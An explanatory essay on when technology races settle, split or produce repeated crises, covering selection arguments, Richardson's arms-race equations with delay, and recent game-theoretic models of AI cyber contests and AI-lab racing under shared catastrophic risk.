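# When technology races settle and when they produce repeated crises

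## What it means for a race to settle, to split the field or to keep producing crises

A technology race is a competition in which each actor's reward depends on being ahead of the others, so one actor's speed changes what the others should do. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships from the late 1890s to 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Today, trading firms race to place orders faster, and AI companies and governments are racing to develop AI. Past races have ended in different ways. The Anglo-German race lasted until the two countries went to war. The victors of that war soon began another naval race, which the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted for a time. Does a lasting order or a run of crises follow once a race has changed the viable options of everyone in it?

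### How competition narrows the choices

The process begins when one actor starts using a faster or cheaper method. Its rivals do not have to follow at first, but the adopter sells more or arms more quickly, partly by taking share from them. Some rivals copy the method, which increases the pressure on the rest. An actor that still refuses loses customers, money or territory and becomes less able to hold out, until it must either adopt the method or be replaced by an actor that has.

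Behaviour is viable if, given what rivals do, an actor can keep it up without being driven out, conquered or made irrelevant by them. What rivals do matters most, because the same behaviour can be viable against some rivals and not against others. Suppose a careful firm tests its products thoroughly before it sells them, while fast firms skip most of the testing. The careful firm earns 10 − 4x, where x is the share of its rivals that are fast, and it needs 8 to stay in business. It earns 10 if no rivals are fast, 8 if half are and 6 if all are, so care is viable as long as at most half the rivals are fast.

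The number 4 in the example measures the intensity of the rivalry, meaning how much fast rivals take from a careful one. If it were 2, the careful firm would survive even if all its rivals were fast. If it were 8, the firm would fail as soon as more than a quarter of its rivals were fast. The survival threshold can also vary. With a rivalry of 4, an owner content with earnings of 6 could stay careful whatever the others did.

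That threshold lies below what the best firm earns. This follows Alchian (1950), who argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a firm survives by making some profit, not necessarily the greatest profit possible. Survival depends on how a firm compares with its actual competitors, so firms can stay lazy if their competitors are lazy too. The process works even if nobody understands it. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. Soon, only travellers on that road would still be moving. If the petrol were moved to another road, a different set of travellers would keep going, though none of them had changed course. Similarly, an industry can change quickly without any manager changing their mind, because careful firms close and fast ones open.

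The political scientist Allan Dafoe made the corresponding argument about whole societies in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Technological determinism refers to views that give technology a large and partly independent role in shaping society, and by then scholars mostly used the term to dismiss one another. Dafoe proposed a mechanism that could make a version of it true: economic and military competition selects among technologies and institutions, which confines their development to certain paths. The article treats this as a special case of a broader theory of selection, which also covers settings where people's ideas and local politics decide the outcome. Selection is easier to see over several centuries, when it is clear which choices lasted, than in a study of one design office, where a historian sees people choosing.

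Dafoe, who now works on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the argument in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He used Japan as an example. The Tokugawa government, which ruled for some 250 years, gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. By Dafoe's account the Japanese eventually lost the technology. Then in 1853 an American naval officer, Commodore Perry, arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon and promised to come back with more. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it could last only as long as stronger states left the country alone. The sea had kept the rivalry weak (a low number in place of the 4), and steamships made it stronger.

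Few cases are so clear, because actors usually respond to a defeat they foresee. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its faults before it crashes, and governments likewise reform before an invasion. Dafoe borrows the term "vicarious selection" for this. Such anticipation makes the theory harder to test, because a government that arms out of fear of its rivals can look just like one that arms out of ambition. Dafoe accepts that a critic could attribute the same behaviour to ideology.

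### How strong the pressure is

The main objection is that actors often keep practices that put them at a disadvantage for a very long time. The two centuries without guns are one example, but firms supply plainer evidence. *Why do Management Practices Differ Across Firms and Countries?* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2010) starts from the economist Chad Syverson's finding that, in narrow American manufacturing industries, plants at the 90th percentile produced four times as much per employee as plants at the 10th. Differences in capital and other inputs accounted for only half of the gap. Large differences in productivity exist even among makers of block ice, whose products are very similar. These differences mostly persist, which we would not expect if competition promptly removed firms that fell behind.

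In their review, *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) conclude that competition favors efficient firms in some economies, as Alchian's generation expected, but not in others. Prices depend on which firms hold the capital, so the ranking of firms by profitability changes with the mix of firms. Inefficient firms can then drive out efficient ones, and the process may never settle. A practice that has survived a race is therefore not necessarily the best one available, and the narrowing of choices does not always lead to a single end point.

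The reply is that selection is strong only under intense rivalry. Bloom and Van Reenen's evidence for this in firms comes from almost 6,000 interviews at manufacturers with 100 to 5,000 employees. The interviewers scored 18 management practices without knowing how well each firm was doing. Average management was better where competition was strong, apparently because the worst firms disappeared and the rest improved. Weak competition, family ownership and some kinds of regulation let bad management last. But the survey mostly covers a single point in time, so it cannot establish that competition was the cause.

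The best evidence on states comes from Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System*, which followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. It measured the concentration of power with an index that runs from 0, when all states hold equal shares of the world's people, industry and military strength, to 1, when a single state holds everything. In their theory, states face more rivals capable of a serious challenge when power is less concentrated. Governments ordinarily protect the industries that a new technology would ruin, but they are less willing to do so when they expect trouble from abroad. Consistent with this, the use of new technologies per head grew by 4.26 per cent a year when the index was at its average of 0.28, and by 5.6 per cent when it was one standard deviation lower,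 at 0.24.

That is a large effect, but the sample is effectively smaller than the study's more than 80,000 observations suggest. The world has only one distribution of power in any given year, so the index has fewer than 200 values. Milner and Solstad also found that changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. This makes reverse causation less likely, but something else that changed in the same decades could still explain part of the pattern.

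Their approach has an advantage over most historical arguments of this type because they measure rivalry separately from its supposed result. The history blog The Scholar's Stage, for instance, compares Warring States China, Sengoku Japan and early modern Europe, where states developed similar institutions during prolonged warfare, and likens the process to convergent evolution in biology. Where states have not converged, the blog attributes this to different selection pressures. That may well be right, but it could excuse any exception unless someone has measured the pressure independently.

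Dafoe's account therefore holds conditionally. Competition narrows choices quickly when rivals are close and capable, but slowly or hardly at all when distance, monopoly or a patient owner gives shelter from it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, but says the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences domestic politics.

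### What counts as settling

We can know which behaviour is viable without knowing whether the field will settle. In a game, an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no actor can gain by changing only its own. In the example, suppose that a fast firm earns 12 − 4x, always 2 more than a careful firm facing the same rivals. If all the firms are careful, each earns 10 and any of them could get 12 by switching, so this is not an equilibrium. If all are fast, each earns 8 and any that went back to thorough testing would earn 6. This is an equilibrium, even though every firm earns less than it would if all were careful.

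In a dynamic model, which follows a system through time, an equilibrium is a state that does not change once reached. A state can be an equilibrium in this sense even if it is not one in the sense that no firm could gain by switching. Suppose that managers never switch for gain, and that fast newcomers replace only careful firms that fall below 8. A large field with 30 per cent fast firms will then stay at 30 per cent, although each careful firm could earn more by switching.

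An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A field that is 30 per cent fast is not stable, because if a few more firms go fast, the share rises to 31 per cent and stays there. Enough such shifts would carry the share past half, and then all the careful firms would fail. The all-fast field is stable, because a handful of careful newcomers would earn little more than 6 and fail, and fast firms would replace them.

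A stable race, then, may be neither safe nor desirable. Two powers might keep up an arms race at the same intensity for decades because neither could gain by slowing down alone. Suppose the race's hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens given that it has not happened yet, were 2 per cent a year. Over fifty years the chance of disaster would be about 64 per cent, even if the race remained a stable equilibrium until the disaster happened.

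A regulated equilibrium is a stable state that agreed limits keep in place, with some means of checking for violations and responding to them. A race that is steady only because of fear, cost or habit is not regulated. Suppose the firms in the example all agree to test thoroughly, with a fine of 6 for cheating and inspectors who catch half the cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 but expects to lose 3, so thorough testing by every firm is now an equilibrium. It is stable because a firm that strays does better by returning to thorough testing. If the inspectors catch only a quarter of the cheats, the expected fine drops to 1.5, so firms gain by cheating and the same agreement no longer keeps thorough testing in place.

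A fragmented outcome is a lasting division of the field into blocs with separate suppliers, standards or rules. A brief trade embargo does not qualify if the old suppliers return when it ends. Fragmentation describes how the field is divided, whereas stability describes how it changes over time, so a field can have either or both. For example, each bloc might have working limits of its own while racing the others.

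Two further terms concern races that do not settle. A cascade is a chain in which one actor's move or failure causes the next. Rolling crises are a series in which new crises arrive before the actors have absorbed the last, whether or not one causes the next. Either can occur without the other, though people often confuse them. A chain of bank failures that begins on a Monday and ends in a rescue that Friday is a cascade, but if calm follows, there are no rolling crises. If three unrelated crises arrive in an average year and the authorities need a month to deal with each, they will have no crisis to deal with most of the time. If they need six months for each, they will have one and a half crises under way on average, and these are rolling crises even though they are unrelated.

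A race can produce repeated crises in at least three ways. One is overload, in which separate crises use up the same limited capacity to respond. Another is contagion, in which each crisis sets off more. A third is late correction, in which actors respond to a rival's earlier position, overshoot, and then have to correct for the overshoot.

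## When mutual reaction settles, runs away or oscillates

Late correction is easiest to study in the arms race model that the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson published in 1919. He began putting the causes of war into equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares their influence on the study of arms races to that of supply and demand on economics. The equations describe two rivals, each responding only to the other's arms, its own arms and a fixed grievance. These responses alone can make a race settle or run away, and if they come late, the two sides may swing back and forth instead.

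### The two equations

Let x and y be the two sides' levels of arms. Richardson's equations give the speed at which each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is the first side's reaction to its rival. If the reaction coefficient k is 0.5 a year and the rival has ten warships, this term alone adds five ships a year. The term −ax is self-restraint, because the more arms a side has, the more their cost slows further building. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* describes the restraint coefficients a and b as "internal brakes". The constant g is hostility independent of either side's arsenal, so a side with a positive g would arm even against an unarmed rival. A negative g represents goodwill. The second equation has the same three parts for the other side.

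Richardson left open what x and y measure. They could be military budgets, numbers of warheads or even degrees of hostility. Smith gives one historical rule that looks much like the term ky. Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

### The condition for settling

To see when such a race settles, follow one extra unit of arms. Suppose the first side raises its level by one unit and keeps it there. The rival builds until its own restraint balances the new threat, which happens once its level has risen by l/b. The first side then reacts to that rise and adds k/a for every unit of it. One round trip has therefore turned an increase of 1 into a further increase of kl/ab. If this fraction is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and the build-up stops. If it is above 1, each round adds more. The race settles only if

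ab > kl

so the product of the restraint coefficients must exceed the product of the reaction coefficients. Solving the equations exactly gives the same condition. Because only the products matter, a country can react much more strongly than it restrains itself and the race will still settle if its rival is calm enough.

The simplest case has two identical sides with a restraint coefficient of 1 and constant hostility of 1. At equilibrium each side's level L satisfies 0 = kL − L + 1, so L = 1/(1 − k). With k = 0.5 both sides settle at 2, and with k = 0.9 they settle at 10. With k = 1.1 the formula gives −10, which is impossible for an arsenal, and both sides' levels grow without limit. If both sides start unarmed and the coefficients are yearly rates, each side's level is as follows:

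| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

After a year, the race that will settle at 10 and the race that will never settle differ by about a tenth. Given ordinary measurement error, no one could tell them apart from the early figures alone.

Hostility does not appear in the condition. Doubling it in a race that settles doubles the final level, from 2 to 4 in the mildest case, but the race still settles. Hostility matters more when reaction outweighs restraint. Suppose k is 1.1 and both sides have goodwill of 1 (g = h = −1). There is then an unstable equilibrium with each side holding 10. With the same attitudes, the two countries run away if they start with more than 20 between them and disarm if they start with less.

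A third rival makes settling harder. Smith notes that three countries may be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. With k = 0.6 and the other numbers unchanged, any two of the countries would settle at 2.5. When all three race, each faces two rivals, so its total reaction is 1.2 against a restraint of 1, and the race runs away.

Stability here is a property of the equations, distinct from strategic stability, which has several meanings. Richardson suggested that runaway growth could end in war, and Smith points out that it could in principle end in bankruptcy.

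### What delay does

So far, both sides have responded instantly. Real governments need time to gather intelligence, debate budgets and build factories. The mathematicians Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, make every response late by the same time τ:

dx/dt = ky(t − τ) − ax(t − τ) + g

dy/dt = lx(t − τ) − by(t − τ) + h

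Here y(t − τ) means the rival's level as it was a time τ ago. They prove that a race which would settle without delay still settles if, and only if, τ is below a critical value:

τ\* = π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / [4(ab − kl)]

For two identical sides this reduces to π/(2(a + k)). The critical delay is about 1.05 years when k = 0.5 and 0.83 years when k = 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, the first side reacts strongly (k = 3 against a = 2) and the second very weakly (l = 0.25 against b = 1). Because ab (2) exceeds kl (0.75), this race settles if responses are prompt, but a delay of more than about 0.63 years destabilizes it.

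In 1978 Hill added a time lag to Richardson's equations and arrived at a threshold three times as high as Faria and Martynyuk's. By Hill's figures, the two identical races would stay stable with delays of up to about 3.1 and 2.5 years. Faria and Martynyuk show that a two-year delay already makes both races unstable, and that a longer delay does not restore stability.

The critical delay is shorter in the more reactive race, for a reason that also explains which kind of trouble comes first. Suppose one side is a unit above its equilibrium level and the other a unit below. The leader's level falls because of its own restraint and because it has less to react to in a weak rival. These effects add up, so the gap closes at a rate of a + k, which is 1.5 a year when k = 0.5 and 1.9 when k = 0.9. Now suppose both sides are a unit too high. Restraint pulls each one down while the rival's high level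 pushes it up, so the total returns to equilibrium at a rate of only a − k, which is 0.5 and 0.1 a year for the same values of k.

A strong correction is useful when the information behind it is fresh, but it overshoots when that information is old. At the critical delay, both sides are still responding to the widest gap when the gap has already closed, so they push it just as far the other way, and then the same thing happens in reverse. A full swing takes four times the delay, or about 4.2 years when k = 0.5, and the lead changes hands twice in that time. The combined total would stay steady up to a delay of about 3.1 years when k = 0.5, and up to almost 16 years when k = 0.9. An observer who added up both sides' spending could therefore see a steady total while the lead swung back and forth by growing margins.

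In the linear equations, swings past the critical delay grow for ever. No real race could do that, so Faria and Martynyuk let hostility vary with the size of the arsenals. Let r be the size of the swing, and let m be the amount by which the delay exceeds its critical value. Close to that value, r changes at a rate of

pmr + qr³

where p is always positive and q depends on how hostility behaves when arsenals are large. (The formula assumes that hostility has no quadratic terms, so that small departures above and below the equilibrium mirror each other.)

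If q is negative, the sides fall into a lasting cycle of limited size once the delay passes the critical value. The cycle starts small and grows with the square root of the excess delay, so doubling the excess makes the swings about 1.4 times as large. Faria and Martynyuk expect this where people tire of hostility as arsenals become huge. Each side builds up, relaxes, becomes alarmed and builds up again.

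If q is positive, which happens where larger arsenals make hostility rise faster and faster, the race can run away before the delay reaches its critical value. Small disturbances still die away, but a disturbance above a certain size grows, and nothing in the formula limits it. This threshold shrinks to zero as the delay approaches the critical value. Such a race could look steady for years and then run away after one large shock, with no cycles beforehand as a warning.

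Oscillations can also arise without a fixed delay. In *Effect of Grievance on the Dynamics of Arms Race*, Varma modelled each nation as remembering all of its rival's past conduct, and found oscillations, some of which faded and some of which did not.

### Late brakes and late responses

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible beyond some reaction time, even if both sides want it. That is too strong, because their equations assume that each side is late in responding to its own arsenal as well as to its rival's. A finance ministry may know what its own forces cost long before anyone has counted the enemy's forces.

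Suppose that restraint acts at once, only the reaction to the rival is delayed, and neither side has recently been more than one unit from equilibrium. The delayed reaction can push a side away from equilibrium with a strength of at most k. At one unit away, a side's own restraint pulls it back with a strength of a. If a is greater than k, neither side can move beyond one unit, and the range that contains both sides shrinks over time. So no delay can destabilise identical sides under this condition. The same is true of unequal sides if ab is greater than kl.

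The opposite case, with prompt reaction and late restraint, does have a critical delay. For the identical sides with a = 1, the three versions compare as follows.

| What is late | Critical delay, k = 0.5 | Critical delay, k = 0.9 | What swings first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction and restraint | 1.05 years | 0.83 years | The gap between the sides |
| Restraint only | 1.21 years | 1.03 years | The total |
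| Reaction only | None | None | Nothing |

Delays in a side's restraint therefore matter more than delays in its reaction to the rival. If both are delayed, speeding up the reaction raises the critical delay only slightly, whereas speeding up the restraint removes that limit. This agrees with Faria and Martynyuk's remark that undelayed terms depending on a side's own level usually control the disruptive effect of delays.

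In practice, contracts and budgets determine which kinds of restraint take effect late. A government that has ordered ten battleships may have to go on building them after deciding it has enough. Its restraint is then late even if its spies are excellent. Warships take years to build, so naval races are an obvious place to look for this problem. A right to cancel orders might do more to steady such a race than better intelligence about the enemy.

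Late responses still slow the return to equilibrium, especially where reaction is nearly as strong as restraint. With k = 0.9 and prompt responses, a disturbance that raises both sides' arms takes about 23 years to shrink to a tenth of its size. If each side reacts to its rival five years late, the same decline takes about 130 years. The coefficients will probably have changed by then, so calling the race stable would be true but of little use.

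The result also applies only to sides that react mechanically. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that look ahead and can agree to pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety work does. In its model, a firm is more tempted to abandon pacing when its rival takes longer to respond, because it can build a larger lead in the meantime.

### Two models from 2026

Two recent models apply the same kind of reasoning to contests between attackers and defenders who use AI. They reach very different results.

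*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) describes a contest in which an attacker and a defender of computer systems each decide how much AI to deploy. The attacker's AI makes attacks more potent and the defender's AI less effective. The chance of a breach depends on the strength of the attack relative to the defence. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 20 per cent before either side uses AI. If the defender's AI makes its defences five times as strong, the chance falls to just under 5 per cent. If the attacker's AI then doubles the potency of its attacks and cuts the gain from the defender's AI to a quarter, so that defences are only twice as strong as they were without AI, the chance returns to exactly 20 per cent, although both sides are now paying for AI.

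Unlike Richardson's nations, Bono's players each choose the best level given what the other is doing, and move towards it at a speed proportional to the distance left. This works like a restraint coefficient of 1 with no delay. Bono proves that if there is a single equilibrium, and neither player's best level is ever unlimited, the race reaches that equilibrium from any starting point.

The outcome of the race depends on how steeply the attacker's AI erodes the defence. If erosion is mild, the attacker gives up AI attacks because they are not worthwhile against even a moderately strong defence. In an intermediate range, the attacker invests more as the defence grows, because there is more to erode, but invests less as it grows further. The race may overshoot but still settles. If erosion is steep, both sides keep investing heavily, which Bono calls "a costly steady state".

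The proof requires that the attacker's AI erode defences no faster than a certain rate and that the players adjust smoothly or in small steps. If erosion is faster (exponential, for example), there may be several equilibria, and which one the race reaches could depend on where it starts. Large steps can overshoot, and they raise much the same problem as delay, because a firm that revises its security budget once a year acts on old information for most of that year.

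Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study attackers and defenders in a financial system that relies on AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as moving money. The two researchers, who work at the US Federal Reserve, name Richardson as a direct antecedent. Let A be the attacker's capability and P the defender's stock of prevention, such as hard limits on what an agent can do. With their illustrative numbers the equations are

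dA/dt = A(0.5e^(−P) − 0.1)

dP/dt = 0.3 − 0.5A

Without prevention, the attacker's capability (A) grows at a rate of 0.4. Prevention (P) slows this growth by leaving less to attack, and the capability shrinks once P is above 1.61. The defender adds prevention at a constant rate of 0.3, while each unit of attacking capability removes prevention at a rate of 0.5 by opening new ways to cause harm. The two sides balance at A = 0.6 and P = 1.61, but most small disturbances move them away from this point.

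A boundary through the balance point divides containment from runaway. The equations imply that a defender with a prevention stock of 1 can contain an attacker whose capability is below about 0.39. With a stock of 2, the limit is about 0.74. If the attacker's capability is below the limit, prevention builds up and the hazard rate of a catastrophe falls towards zero. Above the limit, the attacker undoes prevention faster than the defender can add it. The stock runs out in a finite time, after which the hazard rate rises with the attacker's capability. Richardson's two countries with goodwill had the same kind of boundary, at a combined level of 20.

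Nagaraj and Lee find that a defender can avoid this race by removing a dangerous ability entirely, for example by revoking the credential an agent would need to use it. Catastrophe by that route is then impossible however capable the attacker is. In their example, removal has a one-time cost of 2. Detection has to keep up with the attacker, so its total cost, at a discount rate of 10 per cent, is 5 if the attacker never improves and 50 if the attacker improves by 9 per cent a year. The two costs are not fully comparable, because detection limits reversible harm while removal prevents irreversible harm. Many abilities are also too useful to remove.

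The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about what happens at high levels of investment or capability. Bono's players stop investing when another unit of AI costs more than it brings in. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker's capability compounds, and the defender adds prevention at the same rate even when it is losing. They state that no player in their equations optimises anything. A defender that saw the boundary coming would surely try to spend more, but we cannot tell from the model whether it would succeed. Neither paper estimates its coefficients from real attacks. To know which model is closer to the truth, we would need to know how fast attackers' capabilities grow and how quickly defenders can respond.

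### What the equations leave out

Richardson acknowledged that his equations leave out foresight, writing that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A government that did stop to think might hold back because it expected its rival to match any build-up, or build faster in the hope of exhausting the rival. The equations can keep the same form even when governments think ahead. In 1975 the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of the same type from planners choosing the best strategy for a nuclear war. But the coefficients then depend on the planners' aims and the weapons available, and they could change suddenly.

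The model also has no bargaining between the sides and no decision to go to war. A treaty has to be added from outside, but the model can show what the treaty would need to change. In the race with k = 0.9, which settles at 10, suppose the two sides agree to cut their arms to 5 but remain as nervous of each other as before. Once nothing holds them to the agreement, they drift back towards 10 and undo half of the cut in about seven years. If inspections made them less nervous and lowered k to 0.5, they would settle at 2 without any agreed ceiling.

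Another objection is that the restraint term is linear, so every further weapon adds the same amount of restraint. Smith reports an argument by Dagobert Brito and Intriligator that some new military technologies have increasing returns, so that each addition makes the next more worthwhile. Several equilibria are then possible, and arms control might move the rivals from a high one to a low one.

The most damaging objection to Richardson's equations is that they fit the data poorly. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took its exponential growth as support. But this is weak evidence, because two countries whose arms industries lobby successfully at home would show the same growth even if they ignored each other, and so would two countries that were both arming against a third. For this reason, some researchers reject the idea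 of action and reaction entirely and look for the causes of arming inside each country.

Later researchers estimated the equations directly to see whether one side's spending responds to the other's. They had to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate, a number of lags and a period over which the coefficients might hold steady. The results were sensitive to such choices, which leaves a lot of room to try different combinations until one fits. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable Richardson-type relations in spending or capability over time. India and Pakistan fit the model better than most, with signs of a stable relation from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

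Even a good fit and a correct estimate of the restraint coefficient *a* might not show whether delayed restraint could destabilise the race. Smith points out that *a* could measure fatigue from spending, the speed at which a country moves towards a level it has already chosen, or bureaucratic inertia, all of which lead to the same equation. But fatigue may set in years after the money is spent, while a country approaching a chosen level can slow down as it gets closer.

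## When the danger of a shared disaster restrains racers, and when it does not

Richardson's equations leave out the possibility that a race will cause a disaster that ruins every racer. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model around that possibility. In the model, teams compete to develop a powerful AI system, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's level of safety. Competition gives each team a reason to cut safety, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team that does so gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

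The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to one another, whereas real racers can watch their rivals and change speed. If they all fear the same disaster, they might hold back without a treaty. Researchers have since studied when this would happen, and they disagree. In some accounts, a large enough danger makes restraint an equilibrium, but in another the size of the danger makes no difference.

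### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and its progress sets a threshold below which capability is harmless. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk of disaster at any moment stays the same or rises as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. This risk comes from systems that already exist, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety research catches up.

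A firm with capability A₁ facing a rival with capability A₂ earns

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

per unit of time. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Because α is greater than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Each firm wants the largest expected stream of profits, discounted at rate r.

Pacing here means following the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The theorem compares these two rates with the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, changing rate.

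| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two rates | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

The theorem covers only strategies that depend on the current positions of the firms and the threshold. But permanent pacing would be impossible below the lower rate even if firms could remember past conduct and punish any lapse by racing forever, because either firm could guarantee itself the payoff from racing, whatever the other did.

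The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because the firms hurt each other. If β were zero, the two cutoffs would coincide and each firm would do whatever the danger warranted.

### What a lone slowdown is worth

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0. The time unit is arbitrary, but if it is ten years, a racing firm's own progress raises its profit by 20 per cent a year and its rival's racing lowers it by 10 per cent a year. Both firms are impatient, discounting the future at 30 per cent a year. The cutoffs are then hazard rates of 5 and 10 per cent a year. At a constant hazard just under 5 per cent a year, ten years of racing would bring disaster with a probability of about 39 per cent, and pacing would still not be an equilibrium.

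At an effective hazard of 0.9 (9 per cent a year), both racing and pacing are equilibria. For two firms level at the threshold, permanent pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of current profit and permanent racing is worth 1/(2 + 0.9) = 0.3448, so both firms would prefer to pace.

A firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, but a firm that is level with its rival cannot, because the rival then takes the lead and the hazard stays the same. In the example, the leader is at the threshold with its rival 0.1 behind, and it slows to the speed of safety research. The rival keeps racing and catches up after 0.2 time units. During that time the leader faces no risk, but its profit stays flat because the rival's progress cancels out its own.

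Whether the leader should slow down depends on how it expects its rival to behave once they are level. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing without its lead, and slowing down is worth 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, 1.5 per cent less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing all along. If the rival starts pacing instead, slowing down is worth about 0.370, which is 7 per cent more than racing all along.

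The same arithmetic explains the upper cutoff, a hazard of 1.0. At a discount rate of 3, a flat profit is worth 1/3 per unit. The value of slowing down temporarily against a rival that always races is a weighted average of 1/3 and the value of racing. When the hazard exceeds 1.0, racing is worth less than 1/3, so a leader at the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does.

Pacing may be an equilibrium that the firms cannot reach from their current position. Suppose they are level but already above the threshold, with a constant hazard of 0.9. To reach safety, they must pause until safety research catches up, and in the meantime their profits stay flat and the danger continues. By the paper's formulas, pausing is better than racing only if the pause lasts less than about 0.12 time units, or fifteen months if the unit is ten years. If safety research needs longer than that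 to catch up, even firms that would have paced from the start keep racing.

Faster safety research favours pacing because a firm that paces gives up less growth. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.45, which previously allowed only racing, then allows only pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research is almost as fast as a racing firm. Patience also favours pacing in that case, because a patient firm gives more weight to the higher hazards that come late in a race.

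### How long a rival can stay in the dark

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's speed at once. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also has a version in which new capability stays hidden for a fixed detection lag L. This capability brings in no profit and creates no risk until the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks away from pacing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races forever, but it never closes the gap because both firms are moving at full speed.

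With the numbers above and a constant hazard λ, breaking away is worth

1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]

With no lag, this equals 1/(2 + λ), the value of an open race. As the lag grows, it rises towards 1/(1.5 + λ), the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. Pacing survives as long as the whole expression is at most 0.4.

| Constant hazard | Value of an open race | Value if the rival never notices | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
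|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

If the time unit is ten years, firms facing a hazard of 9 per cent a year could keep pacing even if they took about six years to detect a breakaway. At 6 per cent a year, they would need to detect it within about ten and a half months. Openness matters most when the danger is only moderately above the lower cutoff. Pacing is impossible below that cutoff, however much openness there is, and requires no openness at or above the upper cutoff.

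The paper suggests that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, follow their internal work. A shorter lag would make pacing easier to sustain, but it would not make the firms choose it. Two firms that start in equal positions can end up racing however short the lag is, because neither would reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

### A race to one irreversible act

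Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people at most or all cognitive work. Each of two countries can deploy an AGI, and the game ends when one of them does. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D, no matter who caused it. The expected payoffs are

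leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is.

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and that the winner takes the whole prize of 100. If a catastrophe costs 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower 50. If it costs 1,000, the leader expects to lose 460 and the follower 500. Leading is better by 40 in both cases. A country with no rival would deploy only if the prize were above 120 in the first case and 1,020 in the second, but a country with a rival deploys once the prize exceeds 20. When the prize is between 20 and the no-rival threshold, countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this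 range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

The prospect of a worse catastrophe can even speed up deployment if each country trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose a country puts the chance of safety at 50 per cent for its own system and 40 per cent for its rival's. With D at 100, leading reduces the expected harm from catastrophe by 10. That reduction is enough to justify deployment, so the country would deploy even without a prize, just to prevent its rival from doing so.

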